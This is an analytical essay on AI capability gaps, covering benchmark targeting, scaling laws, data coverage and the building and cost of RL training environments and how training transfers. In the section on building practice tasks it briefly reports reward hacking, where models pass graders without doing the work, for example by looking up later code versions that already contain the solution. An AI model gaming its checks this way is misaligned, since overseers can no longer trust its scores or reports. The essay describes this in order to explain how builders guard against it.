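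These results do not establish a capability gap, because neither trial had a human comparison group and most people who started a business from nothing would also have lost money after three days. The invoices and the spam are better evidence of a weakness, because a sensible person would not have sent them. Repeated losses also don't mean that models have stopped improving at business, since each trial was harder than the one before. Claudius had colleagues who wanted snacks, while the models in the latest trial had to think of a product and find strangers to buy it. The foundation behind ARC-AGI also raises the difficulty when it replaces a test that models have mastered. Because testers keep moving to harder tasks, there will always be a current list of things AI can't do, however quickly models master the old ones.

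### Why optimists expect more of the same

A few years ago, AI could barely do many of the things it now does best. In 2021 it could not reliably do arithmetic, and it wrote code in short snippets that a person had to check. Five years later it was proving famous conjectures and finishing software projects alone.

Optimists infer that AI will go on acquiring skills it lacks today. Someone who thinks that AI will keep getting better at mathematics and code, but will never learn to plan strategically or handle physical objects, is predicting that a long-running pattern will break. They need to give a reason for that prediction, even if it feels cautious. So does anyone who designs a long project on the assumption that people will always have to do the parts AI is bad at now.

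This is a good argument against treating today's weaknesses as permanent. But it doesn't show which skills AI will gain next or how long each will take, so AI's abilities could stay uneven for two more years or for twenty.

### The problem of selective targeting

The record mostly covers famous weaknesses, which are not a fair sample of all weaknesses. Developers have a reason to fix a failure once it is famous, so we may learn little from its disappearance about the failures that nobody has noticed.

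In One Useful Thing, Mollick borrows the term "reverse salient" from the historian Thomas Hughes, who noticed that the growth of electrical systems often stalled on a single problem. Mollick says AI companies concentrate on such problems, and when they solve one, everything that depended on it improves at once. For example, models could already summarise a topic well, but they had to build slides by writing code. When Google released a much better image generator, Nano Banana Pro, a model could draw each slide instead. He expects progress to continue in sudden jumps, with new weaknesses becoming apparent after each one.

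The foundation behind ARC-AGI-3 published an analysis of how models were failing, and OpenAI investigated its own low score. Chollet mentions "a lot of back and forth" between the two about how to test OpenAI's model. Outsiders can't rule out that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on similar games, though none of this proves that it did. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive and complained that so little was known about how it works. He considered the robustness of its new ability the key question, and expected it to have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world.

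Targeted work has raised scores sharply in the contest for outside teams, where entrants run their systems offline on limited hardware. The winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that reached 87.22% on the public leaderboard. It combines a freely available Chinese model with several agents that write and test programs, a further step that revises their answers, and extra reinforcement learning. Frieder credits the result to the combination of many such choices.

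Faisal mentions a still more telling entry, a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch. It was less than a two-thousandth the size of the model Frieder used, yet it scored 35.69%, about twelve times o3's score in 2025. Nobody would consider it more capable than o3 in general. Training on that kind of puzzle alone can evidently overcome much of a benchmark's difficulty.

Building tests from questions that models got wrong also exaggerates later progress. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, gets 80% of them right and makes its errors purely at random. If a researcher makes a test from the 200 or so questions it missed, its starting score is zero. On a second try, the same model will get about 80% without having improved. Real errors are less random, and the effect was small for Humanity's Last Exam. Phan and colleagues had rejected questions that leading models could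 answer, but when they ran models on the finished exam, the best still got only 8%. The effect could be large for collections of amusing failures that people post after a single try.

Optimists can reasonably argue that if naming a weakness is enough to get it fixed within a year or so, weaknesses won't last long, because naming them is easy. The argument is weaker if there are thousands of important gaps scattered through particular jobs, or if nobody can write a rule that lets a computer score them. ARC-AGI and Humanity's Last Exam both have definite right answers, so how fast models improved on them is a poor guide to progress on work that has none.

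### How to tell general progress from targeting

If developers never see the questions on a private test, a model can't have memorised the answers. But when the format is public, developers can still have the model practise on thousands of similar questions, and the tiny puzzle-solver shows how much that helps. *ARC Prize 2025* already warned of new forms of contamination. A high score on a private test therefore shows that a model has learned a type of task, but not whether the skill extends any further.

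New families of tasks are more informative because they show whether a skill carries over. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. On ARC Prize's list, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small have similar scores on ARC-AGI-2 (83.9% and 81.7%) but very different ones on ARC-AGI-3 (72.4% and 2.6%). Some of that difference may come from the setup, but mastering ARC-AGI-2's puzzles did not guarantee any skill at ARC-AGI-3's games.

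The clearest way to separate general improvement from targeting is to compare first-attempt scores, meaning the scores of models that developers finished before anyone outside a test's design team had heard of the test. If general ability is growing, these scores should rise from one new test to the next. If progress comes mostly from developers targeting known tests, scores on each new test should start near zero and climb only after its release. ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 both fit the second pattern, but they are limited evidence for it because the ARC Prize Foundation chooses tasks that current models fail. For a fair trial, researchers would have to choose tasks without checking how models do on them, for example by sampling from what people do in an ordinary working week.

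A controlled experiment could separate the effect of publicity from that of general progress. Researchers could collect 100 current weaknesses, publish a random half and keep the rest secret. If new models a year later had overcome 40 of the 50 published weaknesses and 15 of the 50 secret ones, general progress would account for 30% of the weaknesses closing in each half, and publicity for the further 50 percentage points in the published half. Equal rates in both halves would support the optimists' reading. The secret weaknesses would have to differ in kind from the published ones, or training against the published ones would help with both.

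ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than the application of known ones. A high score from GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would be strong evidence of general progress, because both models came out before the test. A low score would be only weak evidence against it, since the designers are looking for tasks that such models can't do.

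## Does making models larger close gaps by itself?

Larger models trained on more data are usually better at many things, and some gaps close. But scaling lowers a model's average error, which can fall a lot while particular weaknesses remain. Companies also change their data and methods with almost every new model, so it is hard to tell how much of any improvement came from size.

### How error falls with scale

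A model's loss, or log-perplexity, is its average pre-training penalty (−log *p* per token) on text outside the training data. Loss falls with scale in a regular way, which researchers call a scaling law. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, cite a 2020 measurement by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, who found that the loss *L* fell with the number of parameters *N* roughly as

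*L* ∝ *N*<sup>−0.076</sup>

Ten times as many parameters multiply the loss by 10<sup>−0.076</sup>, or about 0.84. Each further tenfold increase removes 16% of whatever loss is left.

The pattern also holds for computing power. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the start-up Magic gives the losses of four models it trained with increasing amounts of computing power. The losses are in bits per byte of text, and lower is better.

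| Training compute (operations, approximate) | Private code | Research papers | Worked maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>21</sup> | 0.246 | 0.527 | 0.890 |
| 10<sup>22</sup> | 0.222 | 0.463 | 0.770 |
| 10<sup>23</sup> | 0.202 | 0.407 | 0.647 |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 0.194 | 0.383 | 0.587 |

A thousandfold increase in computing power cut prediction loss by 21% on code, 27% on papers and 34% on maths. None of these three areas involves images or working on a computer, where many of the known gaps are.

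Leading companies rarely publish such figures, but OpenAI did in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. On a test set drawn from OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki reports that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. From GPT-3.5 to that model, the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the correct next token rose from 37% to 47%. A small change in average loss can therefore accompany a very large change in what a model can do.

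The decline has also sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. This is strong evidence that pre-training is still producing gains, but weaker evidence that scaling is responsible, because OpenAI plotted the loss against dates. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) would like to see the loss plotted against computing power, which would help show how much of the fall came from larger training runs and how much from better data and methods.

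Training methods can matter as much as size. Magic estimates that its method needs about a fiftieth of the computing power used to train DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, to predict code equally well. Magic has an interest in that comparison, but even a much smaller reduction would help as much as a large increase in scale.

Loss also does not capture anything that happens after pre-training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be when pre-training ends, but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Kaplan led the 2020 measurement and is now chief science officer at Anthropic.

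### Aschenbrenner's extrapolation

Leopold Aschenbrenner explained the reasoning behind his chart in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He counted tenfold increases in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with efficiency gains from better algorithms. An algorithm that achieves the same result with a tenth of the computation counts as one tenfold increase.

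Aschenbrenner estimated that effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 and GPT-4, while models went from a preschooler's level to a smart high-schooler's. His best guess was that it would grow by another five orders of magnitude, or 100,000-fold, in the four years after GPT-4. He reasoned that a second jump of that size could produce models able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, which he called "strikingly plausible".

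Only about half of that growth was scaling in the strict sense, because he expected computing power and algorithms to each contribute about half an order of magnitude a year. Though his is the best-known case for scaling, he also relied on what he called "unhobbling", meaning changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as giving it tools or time to think. He acknowledged that GPT-4 was uneven, but blamed most of its limitations on hobbling and thought that raw intelligence was mostly there.

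Many of the changes he hoped for have since happened. In 2024 models mostly answered without thinking first and could barely use a computer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that fills in online forms, installs and tests software, and organises calendars. He also listed long-term memory, but models still lack continual learning. The date he gave for an automated researcher has not passed yet.

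Computing power has grown less steadily than his straight line shows. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less computing power to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Even so, it found dramatic gains on benchmarks from GPT-4 to GPT-5, as it did from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

The weakest part of the extrapolation is the comparison to school levels. A smart high-schooler can do almost everything a preschooler can, but a model can succeed at advanced tasks and still fail at much simpler ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths problems, but did far worse than people on Elorian's questions about pictures, and no age or level of schooling describes both results. Extrapolating from a model's most impressive abilities is therefore a poor way to predict when its other abilities will catch up.

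### Why the average can fall while gaps remain

Michaud and colleagues proposed the quantization model to explain why loss falls smoothly although particular abilities sometimes appear suddenly. They treat a language model's knowledge as many separate skills, such as recalling a fact or continuing a numbered list, each of which the model has either learned or not. Some skills help with prediction far more often than others. In their account, a well-trained model learns the most useful skills first, and scaling lets it learn more of the less useful ones.

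Rank the skills by how often the training text calls for them, so that skill 1 is the most common. Suppose that skill *k* comes up in proportion to

*k*<sup>−(1+*a*)</sup>

where *a* is a positive number. A model that has learned the first *n* skills still makes errors wherever the text calls for a later one. Adding up the frequencies of all the later skills gives the error that remains:

remaining error ∝ *n*<sup>−*a*</sup>

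This is a power law like the ones researchers observe. If *a* is 0.5, a model that goes from 100 skills to 10,000, a hundredfold increase, has 100<sup>−0.5</sup>, or a tenth, of the avoidable error it had before. The 100th skill comes up a thousandth as often as the first, and the 10,000th a millionth as often. The model still lacks every skill after the 10,000th.

The resources needed to learn those extra skills depend on what limits the model. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, learning a hundred times as many skills takes a hundred times as many parameters. If the model instead needs a fixed number of examples of each skill, learning that many takes a thousand times as much data, because the extra skills are much rarer.

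The list ranks skills by how often they appear in text, but people don't acquire skills in that order. Nearly everyone learns to judge whether two more books will fit on a shelf, but people rarely write down how they do it. Such a skill could be near the top of a person's list but very far down a model's. A model without it would have a capability gap, even though its average error would hardly change.

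Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a small neural network had to say whether a particular set of three binary digits, hidden among 100, added up to an odd or an even number. All the subtasks were equally hard, but the most common appeared about 6,000 times as often as the rarest. This difference in frequency alone made the network's abilities very uneven. Average error fell smoothly as the network or the amount of data grew, but on each subtask the network went from guessing to success at a particular scale, generally at smaller scales for more common subtasks.

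Real language models fit the theory less neatly. The researchers examined Pythia, a family of small open models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. Across the first six models, the loss fell with an exponent of 0.083. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in parameters leaves 68% of the loss, and reducing it to a tenth by size alone would take about a trillion times as many parameters. Predictions of most tokens improved at several model sizes rather than all at once, which suggests that many skills contribute to each prediction.

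They also sorted 10,000 of the smallest model's correct predictions into groups that seemed to rely on the same skill. Group size fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of −1.24, compared with the −1.08 that the theory predicts. The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but is only weak evidence for it.

The derivation assumes, for simplicity, that skills are independent, that each prediction needs at most one, and that every skill reduces the error by the same amount where it applies. In reality, some skills build on others, as long division builds on subtraction. Michaud and colleagues consider their riskiest assumption to be that everything a model learns comes in separate pieces. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) extends the theory and suggests that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel.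 If so, a rare skill would often be unreliable rather than absent.

A model's abilities can stay uneven as it scales, even if models learn in no fixed order. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) represents a model's knowledge as points scattered at random over a space of tasks, and scaling as adding more points. Extra points never make the model less certain about any task, but they still land in clumps. If the tasks lay along a line, ten times as many points would cut the average distance between neighbours to a tenth, but about 5% of the distances would still be more than three times the average, however many points there were. Under these assumptions, scaling could eventually close a model's gaps by making it good enough to match people on every task, while its abilities remained uneven.

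### Are gaps in ability really gaps in data?

The quantization model implies that developers can close a gap without making an AI model larger. Suppose a skill appears ten times in the training data, but a model needs 1,000 examples to learn it. The developer could collect a hundred times as much data of every kind, or add 990 examples of that skill. The second option is far cheaper if somebody has noticed the gap and can find or create the examples.

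On this view, a model's gaps depend on which data it gets. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, by a writer using the name lvwerra, explains the history of language models this way. The first models were good at things that are plentiful on the internet, such as recipes and gift ideas, but bad at coding and mathematics, for which good examples were sparse or buried among poor ones.

On this account, coding improved quickly because software developers leave a rich record of their work. Each year there are about 28 million public code repositories, with over a billion recorded changes and 500 million accepted proposals for changes. The record includes mistakes, corrections and arguments about them as well as finished programs. For mathematics, companies searched the web for university exercises and similar material, then generated more. The developers of Qwen2.5-Math, a Chinese model,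 gathered up to a trillion tokens of such material.

Laboratory science is the essay's main example of a remaining gap. Published papers describe results but usually leave out the failed experiments, the changes of plan and the discussions with colleagues. Models can't easily invent this material, because checking it often requires a real experiment. Lvwerra expects models to remain weak at science until someone records how it is done.

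AI-generated data can fill some gaps under the right conditions. A model asked for stories about a historic event will keep returning to the same few subjects (in a quick test, three of Claude's four stories were about the Lighthouse of Alexandria), but giving it an encyclopedia article as a starting point adds variety and keeps the stories accurate. Developers can also generate many attempts and keep only the correct ones when a computer can check the results. Smaller models can then learn from the answers of larger ones, a process called distillation. The Chinese company DeepSeek used a complicated training process to teach its R1 model to reason, then passed much of that ability on to far smaller models by training them on R1's written reasoning, so an ability that first appears in a large model evidently does not always require a large model.

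The history fits the claim that data closes gaps, but it doesn't show that data was the cause. Computers can also grade answers in code and mathematics, and companies have invested heavily in human work in both fields. Lvwerra attributes most of the progress in mathematics to better datasets but doesn't measure how much each of these causes contributed. If grading matters more than examples, a complete record of laboratory work might help less than the essay suggests.

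### Can the training process itself favour some abilities?

Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, argue that scaling need not remove unevenness because of how training distributes improvement. Let *C<sub>i</sub>* be a model's score on ability *i*, and ∇*C<sub>i</sub>* the direction in which a change to the parameters would raise that score fastest. If *g* is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, the share of a training step that affects ability *i* is

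*E<sub>i</sub>* = |∇*C<sub>i</sub>* · *g*| / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> |∇*C<sub>j</sub>* · *g*|

An ability has a large share when the changes that reduce the loss also affect it strongly. If the loss depends mostly on predicting the next few words and only slightly on keeping to a long plan, planning will improve slowly, and a larger model trained the same way will have the same imbalance. Shu and Wei predict that scaling under a narrow objective will raise performance broadly but leave some unevenness that more scale can't remove. They suggest that developers add a separate training objective for each neglected ability.

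The theory also allows for transfer, where training that improves one ability also improves another. This happens when their gradients, ∇*C<sub>i</sub>* and ∇*C<sub>j</sub>*, point in similar directions. Whether scaling improves a neglected ability therefore depends on how closely its gradient aligns with those of the favoured abilities. The paper contains no experiments, so it does not estimate how close that alignment is.

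The paper's main theorem, that unequal shares of training must lead to unequal gains, does not hold in general. Suppose one ability improves by two points for each unit of training and another by one. If the first gets one unit and the second gets two, both improve by two points despite their unequal shares, and the paper's assumptions permit this. The paper also measures jaggedness by how much gains vary, not by how much abilities vary. A model that was good at mathematics and poor at vision, and then improved only at vision, would count as very jagged even though its abilities had become more even. The prediction about scaling may still be right, but it remains a hypothesis.

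### The evidence for transfer

Language models have shown some ability to generalize, so Lvwerra's claim that they show "no notable signs of generalization" is too strong. Lvwerra's own essay describes how GPT-2 could attempt many tasks from a written request, without separate training for each, and how GPT-3 could pick up a somewhat new task from a handful of examples. Aschenbrenner gives a more striking example, in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro learned to use a language that was absent from the internet after receiving a dictionary and a grammar in its instructions. The model must have relied on skills acquired from other languages, since it had almost no data on this one.

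Recent mathematical results challenge a second claim in the essay, that models would already be superhuman if companies had superhuman data. Nobody could have trained Claude on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because none existed. OpenAI likewise reports that GPT-6 Astra, which also browses the web and writes software, helped solve long-standing open problems. General-purpose models can therefore go well beyond what people have written down, at least in mathematics.

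This doesn't refute the broader argument about data. Reinforcement learning lets a model generate its own useful data in mathematics, so the supply of data no longer depends on what people know. The essay itself describes this way of filling a gap. This method works much less well for questions whose answers can't be reliably checked.

The mathematical results are also ambiguous evidence about the effect of size. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment together. A general model can still have had extensive specialised training. GPT-6 Astra's success at proofs would show transfer only if most of the skill had come from training on something else, and OpenAI has not published a breakdown of the model's training that would settle this.

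### Comparing models by size

The ideal test of scaling would compare models that differ only in size. In early 2025, Epoch AI came fairly close by comparing xAI's Grok 2 and Grok 3. Grok 3 took 10 to 15 times as much computing power to train and was much better than Grok 2. But it was only somewhat better than the best models from other companies, which had used about a tenth as much computing power. Epoch's explanation was that xAI's methods had been less efficient than other companies', and that some of Grok 3's improvement came from xAI catching up on methods.

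Scaling appears to matter more in comparisons across many models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimated the best score that models could reach after post-training, given the amount of compute used in pre-training. For most tasks this limit was stable over time, so better scores came mainly from more compute. In mathematical reasoning, however, later models did better than earlier ones with the same amount of compute. Scale therefore explains less of AI's progress in mathematics, where that progress has been most striking.

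Some weaknesses barely shrink as models get larger. *Caliper* (2026) tests whether models answer questions about cause and effect by following the causal structure or by relying on familiar words. It measures how much their accuracy drops when the wording changes. The average drop was 7.6 percentage points for the smaller models and 6.7 points for nine models with 70 to 671 billion parameters. The drop was no smaller for models from 2025 and 2026 than for those from 2024. The study appeared before GPT-6 Astra, and the drop is a capability gap only if rewording affects people's accuracy less.

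Even people who expected a great deal from scaling expected it to help with some tasks more than others. In the same early-2025 article, Epoch AI predicted that the next tenfold increase would largely solve tasks at which models already showed some competence, such as programming and mathematics. It expected slower progress on acting independently and staying coherent over long tasks, and doubted that two more years would be enough for models to manage these. The first prediction has held up well, but the second now looks too pessimistic, since GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task. Still, the forgotten bread orders at the Stockholm café were the kind of failure Epoch expected.

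Scaling has reliably reduced prediction error and raised scores on most of the text-based tasks researchers have tracked. There is no comparable evidence that it makes models catch up fastest where they are furthest behind people. To find out, a company could train two models, one a hundred times larger than the other, on the same mixture of data with the same methods, and test both on tasks that most people find easy. Companies have little commercial reason to do this, because a developer who knows about a weakness would rather change the data to fix it than keep the data fixed for an experiment.

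## How much of the progress comes from human work on one task at a time?

Developers often fix a known weakness by having models practise in RL environments, and people still design much of that practice one task at a time. Outsiders can't tell how much of recent progress comes from this work. Whether it could ever cover the whole economy depends on how much practice at one task improves a model at others. If it helps with many other tasks, a few hundred person-years of work might be enough, but if it doesn't, covering the economy could take hundreds of thousands.

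### How to build a practice task

An AI company that wants a model to do the routine work of a financial analyst could use an environment that copies the Bloomberg terminal, a data service that analysts use. Barber and Denain mention this environment in an Epoch AI newsletter, for which they gathered answers from 18 people in the industry. One task in the environment is to find the five-year growth rates of a list of companies.

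Engineers write software that looks and behaves like the terminal, and fill it with data. Someone who knows the work chooses a job that analysts do, then writes the instruction and any background a new colleague would need. That person also works out the right answers and helps write the scoring rule, or grader. For example, if a company's revenue rose from $200 million to $322 million in five years, its compound growth rate was (322/200)<sup>1/5</sup> − 1, or 10% a year. The grader should accept 10% and reject 12.2%, which a model gets by dividing the total growth of 61% by five.

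Much office work has no single right answer. For such tasks, experts write a rubric, a list of statements that a second AI model checks against the result. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated customer-service department at an online computer-parts shop, with more than 2,500 records and 23 software tools. One statement might be, "The reply points out that the power supply is too weak for the customer's graphics card." During training, the first model's reward is the share of statements its work satisfies, so four out of five earns 0.8. In the final test, it passes a task only if its work satisfies all of them.

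The builders then look for ways a model could score well without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. If the terminal's grader only checked that the right number appeared somewhere in the answer, a model could pass by listing every percentage from 1 to 30. In programming tasks, models have looked up later versions of the code that already contained the solution. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality, and one founder said it takes "many many iterations" to achieve.

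Graders can also be unfair to the model. Mechanize, a start-up that makes software-engineering tasks, gives the example of a model told to submit its finished work to a project's main branch. The model made its own copy of the project and submitted the work there. The grader checked only the original, so the model scored zero however well it had written the program.

Difficulty matters because of how the training works. Mehta and colleagues used a common method called GRPO, in which the model attempts each task several times (16 in their case) and the training program compares the attempts with one another. In the method's usual form, each attempt counts for or against the moves it contains by

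(reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of 16 attempts succeed and score 1, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success then counts +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the scores are identical, so the model learns nothing from them.

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees want a model to succeed at a task at least 2–3% of the time before it trains on that task. At a 2% success rate, a set of 16 attempts includes at least one success only 28% of the time, while a set of 64 does so 73% of the time. Once the model succeeds on about 70% of attempts, developers may drop the task for harder ones, so they have to keep replacing tasks as their models improve.

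At Mechanize, one engineer is responsible for a task from idea to submission, which typically takes about a week. AI agents already write most of the code, and the engineer spends the most time testing and correcting the grader. That week produces only one of the many tasks an environment can hold. A copy of a spreadsheet program, for example, might support hundreds.

### What companies spend

The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion over the following year on RL environments, the practice material for AI models. This is little compared with the cost of computing. Barber and Denain put OpenAI's projected 2026 spending on computing power for research and development at about $19 billion.

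Interviewees said most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and a few very complex programming tasks cost $20,000. A copy of a website costs around $20,000, but a good copy of a complex product such as the messaging service Slack can cost about $300,000. Developers pay four to five times as much if they want to be the only customer. Mechanize estimates that training on a task also uses about $2,400 of computing power, so training on a bad task can waste more money than the task cost to make.

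Part of the money goes to companies that recruit specialists. One of the best known is Mercor, which hires lawyers, doctors, researchers and others to train and test models. Its revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, with about 91% coming from companies that develop foundation models, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting on a financial document. In its latest funding round, in November, Mercor raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). It hopes to win more customers among Chinese developers, according to *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* (Osawa).

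The number of people doing this work is harder to establish. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), counts more than five million experts in its network, but most of them can't have done much paid work. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, roughly $410 million for the half-year, or $82 for each of the five million. At an average rate of $100 an hour, that would pay for 4.1 million hours, equivalent to about 4,000 people working full time for six months. At $50 an hour, it would be about 8,000 people.

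Mercor's contractors also rate answers and test finished models, so only some of these hours went into environments. But Mercor has several large competitors, including Surge AI, Scale AI and Handshake, and AI developers have been moving more of the work in-house. The whole industry could easily employ several times as many people as Mercor does.

### Could people cover the whole economy this way?

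O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, breaks each job into tasks. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* counts 18,797 tasks in 923 occupations. If an engineer needed a week to build a practice task for each one and worked 50 weeks a year, the whole set would take about 376 person-years. Mechanize has around 35 staff, so a company ten times its size could finish in just over a year.

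One practice task per O*NET entry is unlikely to be enough, because each entry is a line in a job description and the work behind it varies between employers. The simulated computer-parts shop gives some idea of how much work fuller coverage would take. Its builders made 1,000 training tasks for one department of that one company, and after a single pass through them, the model still failed 63% of new tasks from the same department.

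The table shows how much the total depends on the number of tasks needed.

| Practice tasks needed | Total tasks | Person-years | Cost at $2,000 each | Cost at $20,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per O*NET task | 18,797 | 376 | $38 million | $376 million |
| 1,000 per occupation | 923,000 | 18,460 | $1.8 billion | $18 billion |
| 1,000 per O*NET task | 18.8 million | 376,000 | $38 billion | $376 billion |

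An engineer's week generally costs more than $2,000, so the last column is probably the better guide for tasks as elaborate as Mechanize's. Training on 18.8 million tasks would add about $45 billion in computing costs.

Even the largest figure, $376 billion, is reasonable relative to what automation would be worth, since it is about 2% of total US wages, which Mechanize puts at around $18 trillion a year. Labour would be a tighter limit than money. Ten thousand builders would need almost 38 years to do 376,000 person-years of work, and 100,000 builders would need almost four. Managing them would also be hard, since the industry already finds quality control more difficult than recruiting experts.

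These figures are rough. O*NET includes physical work that nobody can practise in a simulated office, which makes the totals too high, but they are also too low in that jobs change and practice tasks stop being useful. Transfer between tasks could matter more than these errors. If practice at one task made a model good enough at 999 related ones, the first row of the table would be more accurate than the last.

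Outsiders also can't easily tell how much transfer has already happened. Mercor counts only 924 of the 18,797 tasks, or about 5%, as covered by the 29 benchmarks it collected, apparently meaning that each has at least five test questions. The other tasks have few questions or none, so these benchmarks may not clearly show whether a model has improved at them through transfer.

### The argument over transfer

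The AI researcher Zhengdong Wang thinks abilities no longer come in bundles as models grow. "Now we put in the work to unlock each one", he writes (quoted in Reed, 2026, *The Goodhart Singularity*). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel sees evidence for this in AI companies' efforts to build in economically valuable skills in advance, which he argues would be unnecessary if they expected their models to generalise well. Reed agrees, and adds that companies had been scaling up reinforcement learning for well over a year without producing convincing evidence that it generalises.

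Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took the other side in a February 2026 interview with Patel. He compared RL today with the early history of pre-training. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow range of writing and generalised poorly, but later models, trained on text from all over the web, began to handle kinds of writing they had seen little of. RL also began with narrow tasks, such as mathematics problems, and Amodei expects it to generalise as developers add more varied ones. On this view, a company buys a spreadsheet environment more to help its model generalise than to teach it spreadsheets.

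Either view would therefore explain the spending that Patel points to. A company would buy hundreds of environments if each taught only one job, and also if their variety made models generalise.

One weakness of the comparison with pre-training is that the web already existed. Developers could collect text on nearly every subject at little cost per page, while somebody has to build each environment. So even if Amodei is right that training in a broad range of environments produces transfer, building that range may take a long time. We also can't tell from the comparison how many environments would be enough. Patel and Amodei would make different predictions about whether training in more environments makes models better at unfamiliar ones, and this can be measured.

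### What experiments have found

Training a model in one environment mostly improves its performance there. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained small models in one of five simulated settings at a time, including a web shop, a household and a crafting game, and tested them in all five. For the model with 7 billion parameters, the scores work out to an average gain of 41 points in the setting where it had trained and 3 points in the others.

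Individual results varied widely around the average. Training the model to answer questions with a search engine raised its score in the web shop from 29 to 47, while training it in a simple grid world lowered the score to 10. Skills carried over well within a single setting. A model trained only on the web shop's easier tasks improved by 60 points on the harder ones.

The pattern is similar for academic subjects. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 publicly available RL-trained models with their earlier versions, before that training. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9% in the fields where the models had trained and fell by 3.2% in other fields. Training on mathematics improved results in programming, and vice versa, but neither helped with law, finance or medicine. Training on those less structured subjects did help with mathematics and programming.

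Experiments on logic puzzles and similar exercises have had more encouraging results. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), models that practised only algorithmic tasks improved by 29.1% on algebra and 22.3% on geometry. This fits with Hu and colleagues' finding, since algorithmic tasks, algebra and geometry all involve exact, step-by-step reasoning. The result is weaker evidence that such practice would help with a job whose rules are unclear.

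Transfer also depends on things other than how closely two tasks resemble each other. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found in early tests at Meta that scores in unfamiliar settings fell as RL went on, even while scores in the training setting rose. Training transferred best from settings that gave the model a lot of information to sort through and required long plans. For example, practice at Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, carried over to a simulated science laboratory better than practice at household tasks did, although the household tasks look much more like laboratory work. Adding irrelevant details to what the model saw also helped. Developers may therefore be able to get more transfer from the environments they already have, without hiring more experts.

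Several experiments support Amodei's prediction that variety helps. In *LatentGym* (2026), researchers trained a model on three of four small environments, such as the word game Hangman, and tested it on the fourth. Whichever environment they left out, the model did better on it than before training, by 14% on average. Xi and colleagues also got better overall results when they mixed environments.

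In *CrossEnv*, Yu, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained models on jobs that involve several online services, such as booking a restaurant near a hotel at a time that suits a flight's arrival. The success rate of a model with 8 billion parameters rose by 28 percentage points on combinations of services that had appeared together in training, and by 16 points on new combinations of the same services. On a separate test of general assistant work, training on combined jobs led to a score of 20.0%, compared with 15.4% for training on one service at a time and 14.4% for no extra training. Yu and colleagues caution that they have not shown reliable performance in entirely new services.

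Only the computer-parts shop experiment used a fairly large model, a Chinese one with 357 billion parameters. The model gained 11.4 points on new tasks from the shop and 4.5 to 7.4 points on three outside tests. The outside gains averaged about half the gain in the shop, a much larger share than Xi and colleagues found. But all three tests involved using software tools, and one was about customer service in retail, so they were close to what the model had practised. Mehta and colleagues, who work for Surge AI, which sells environments, suggest that realism helped the skills transfer. They did not train a model on an unrealistic environment for comparison, and the Sokoban result suggests that realism is not essential.

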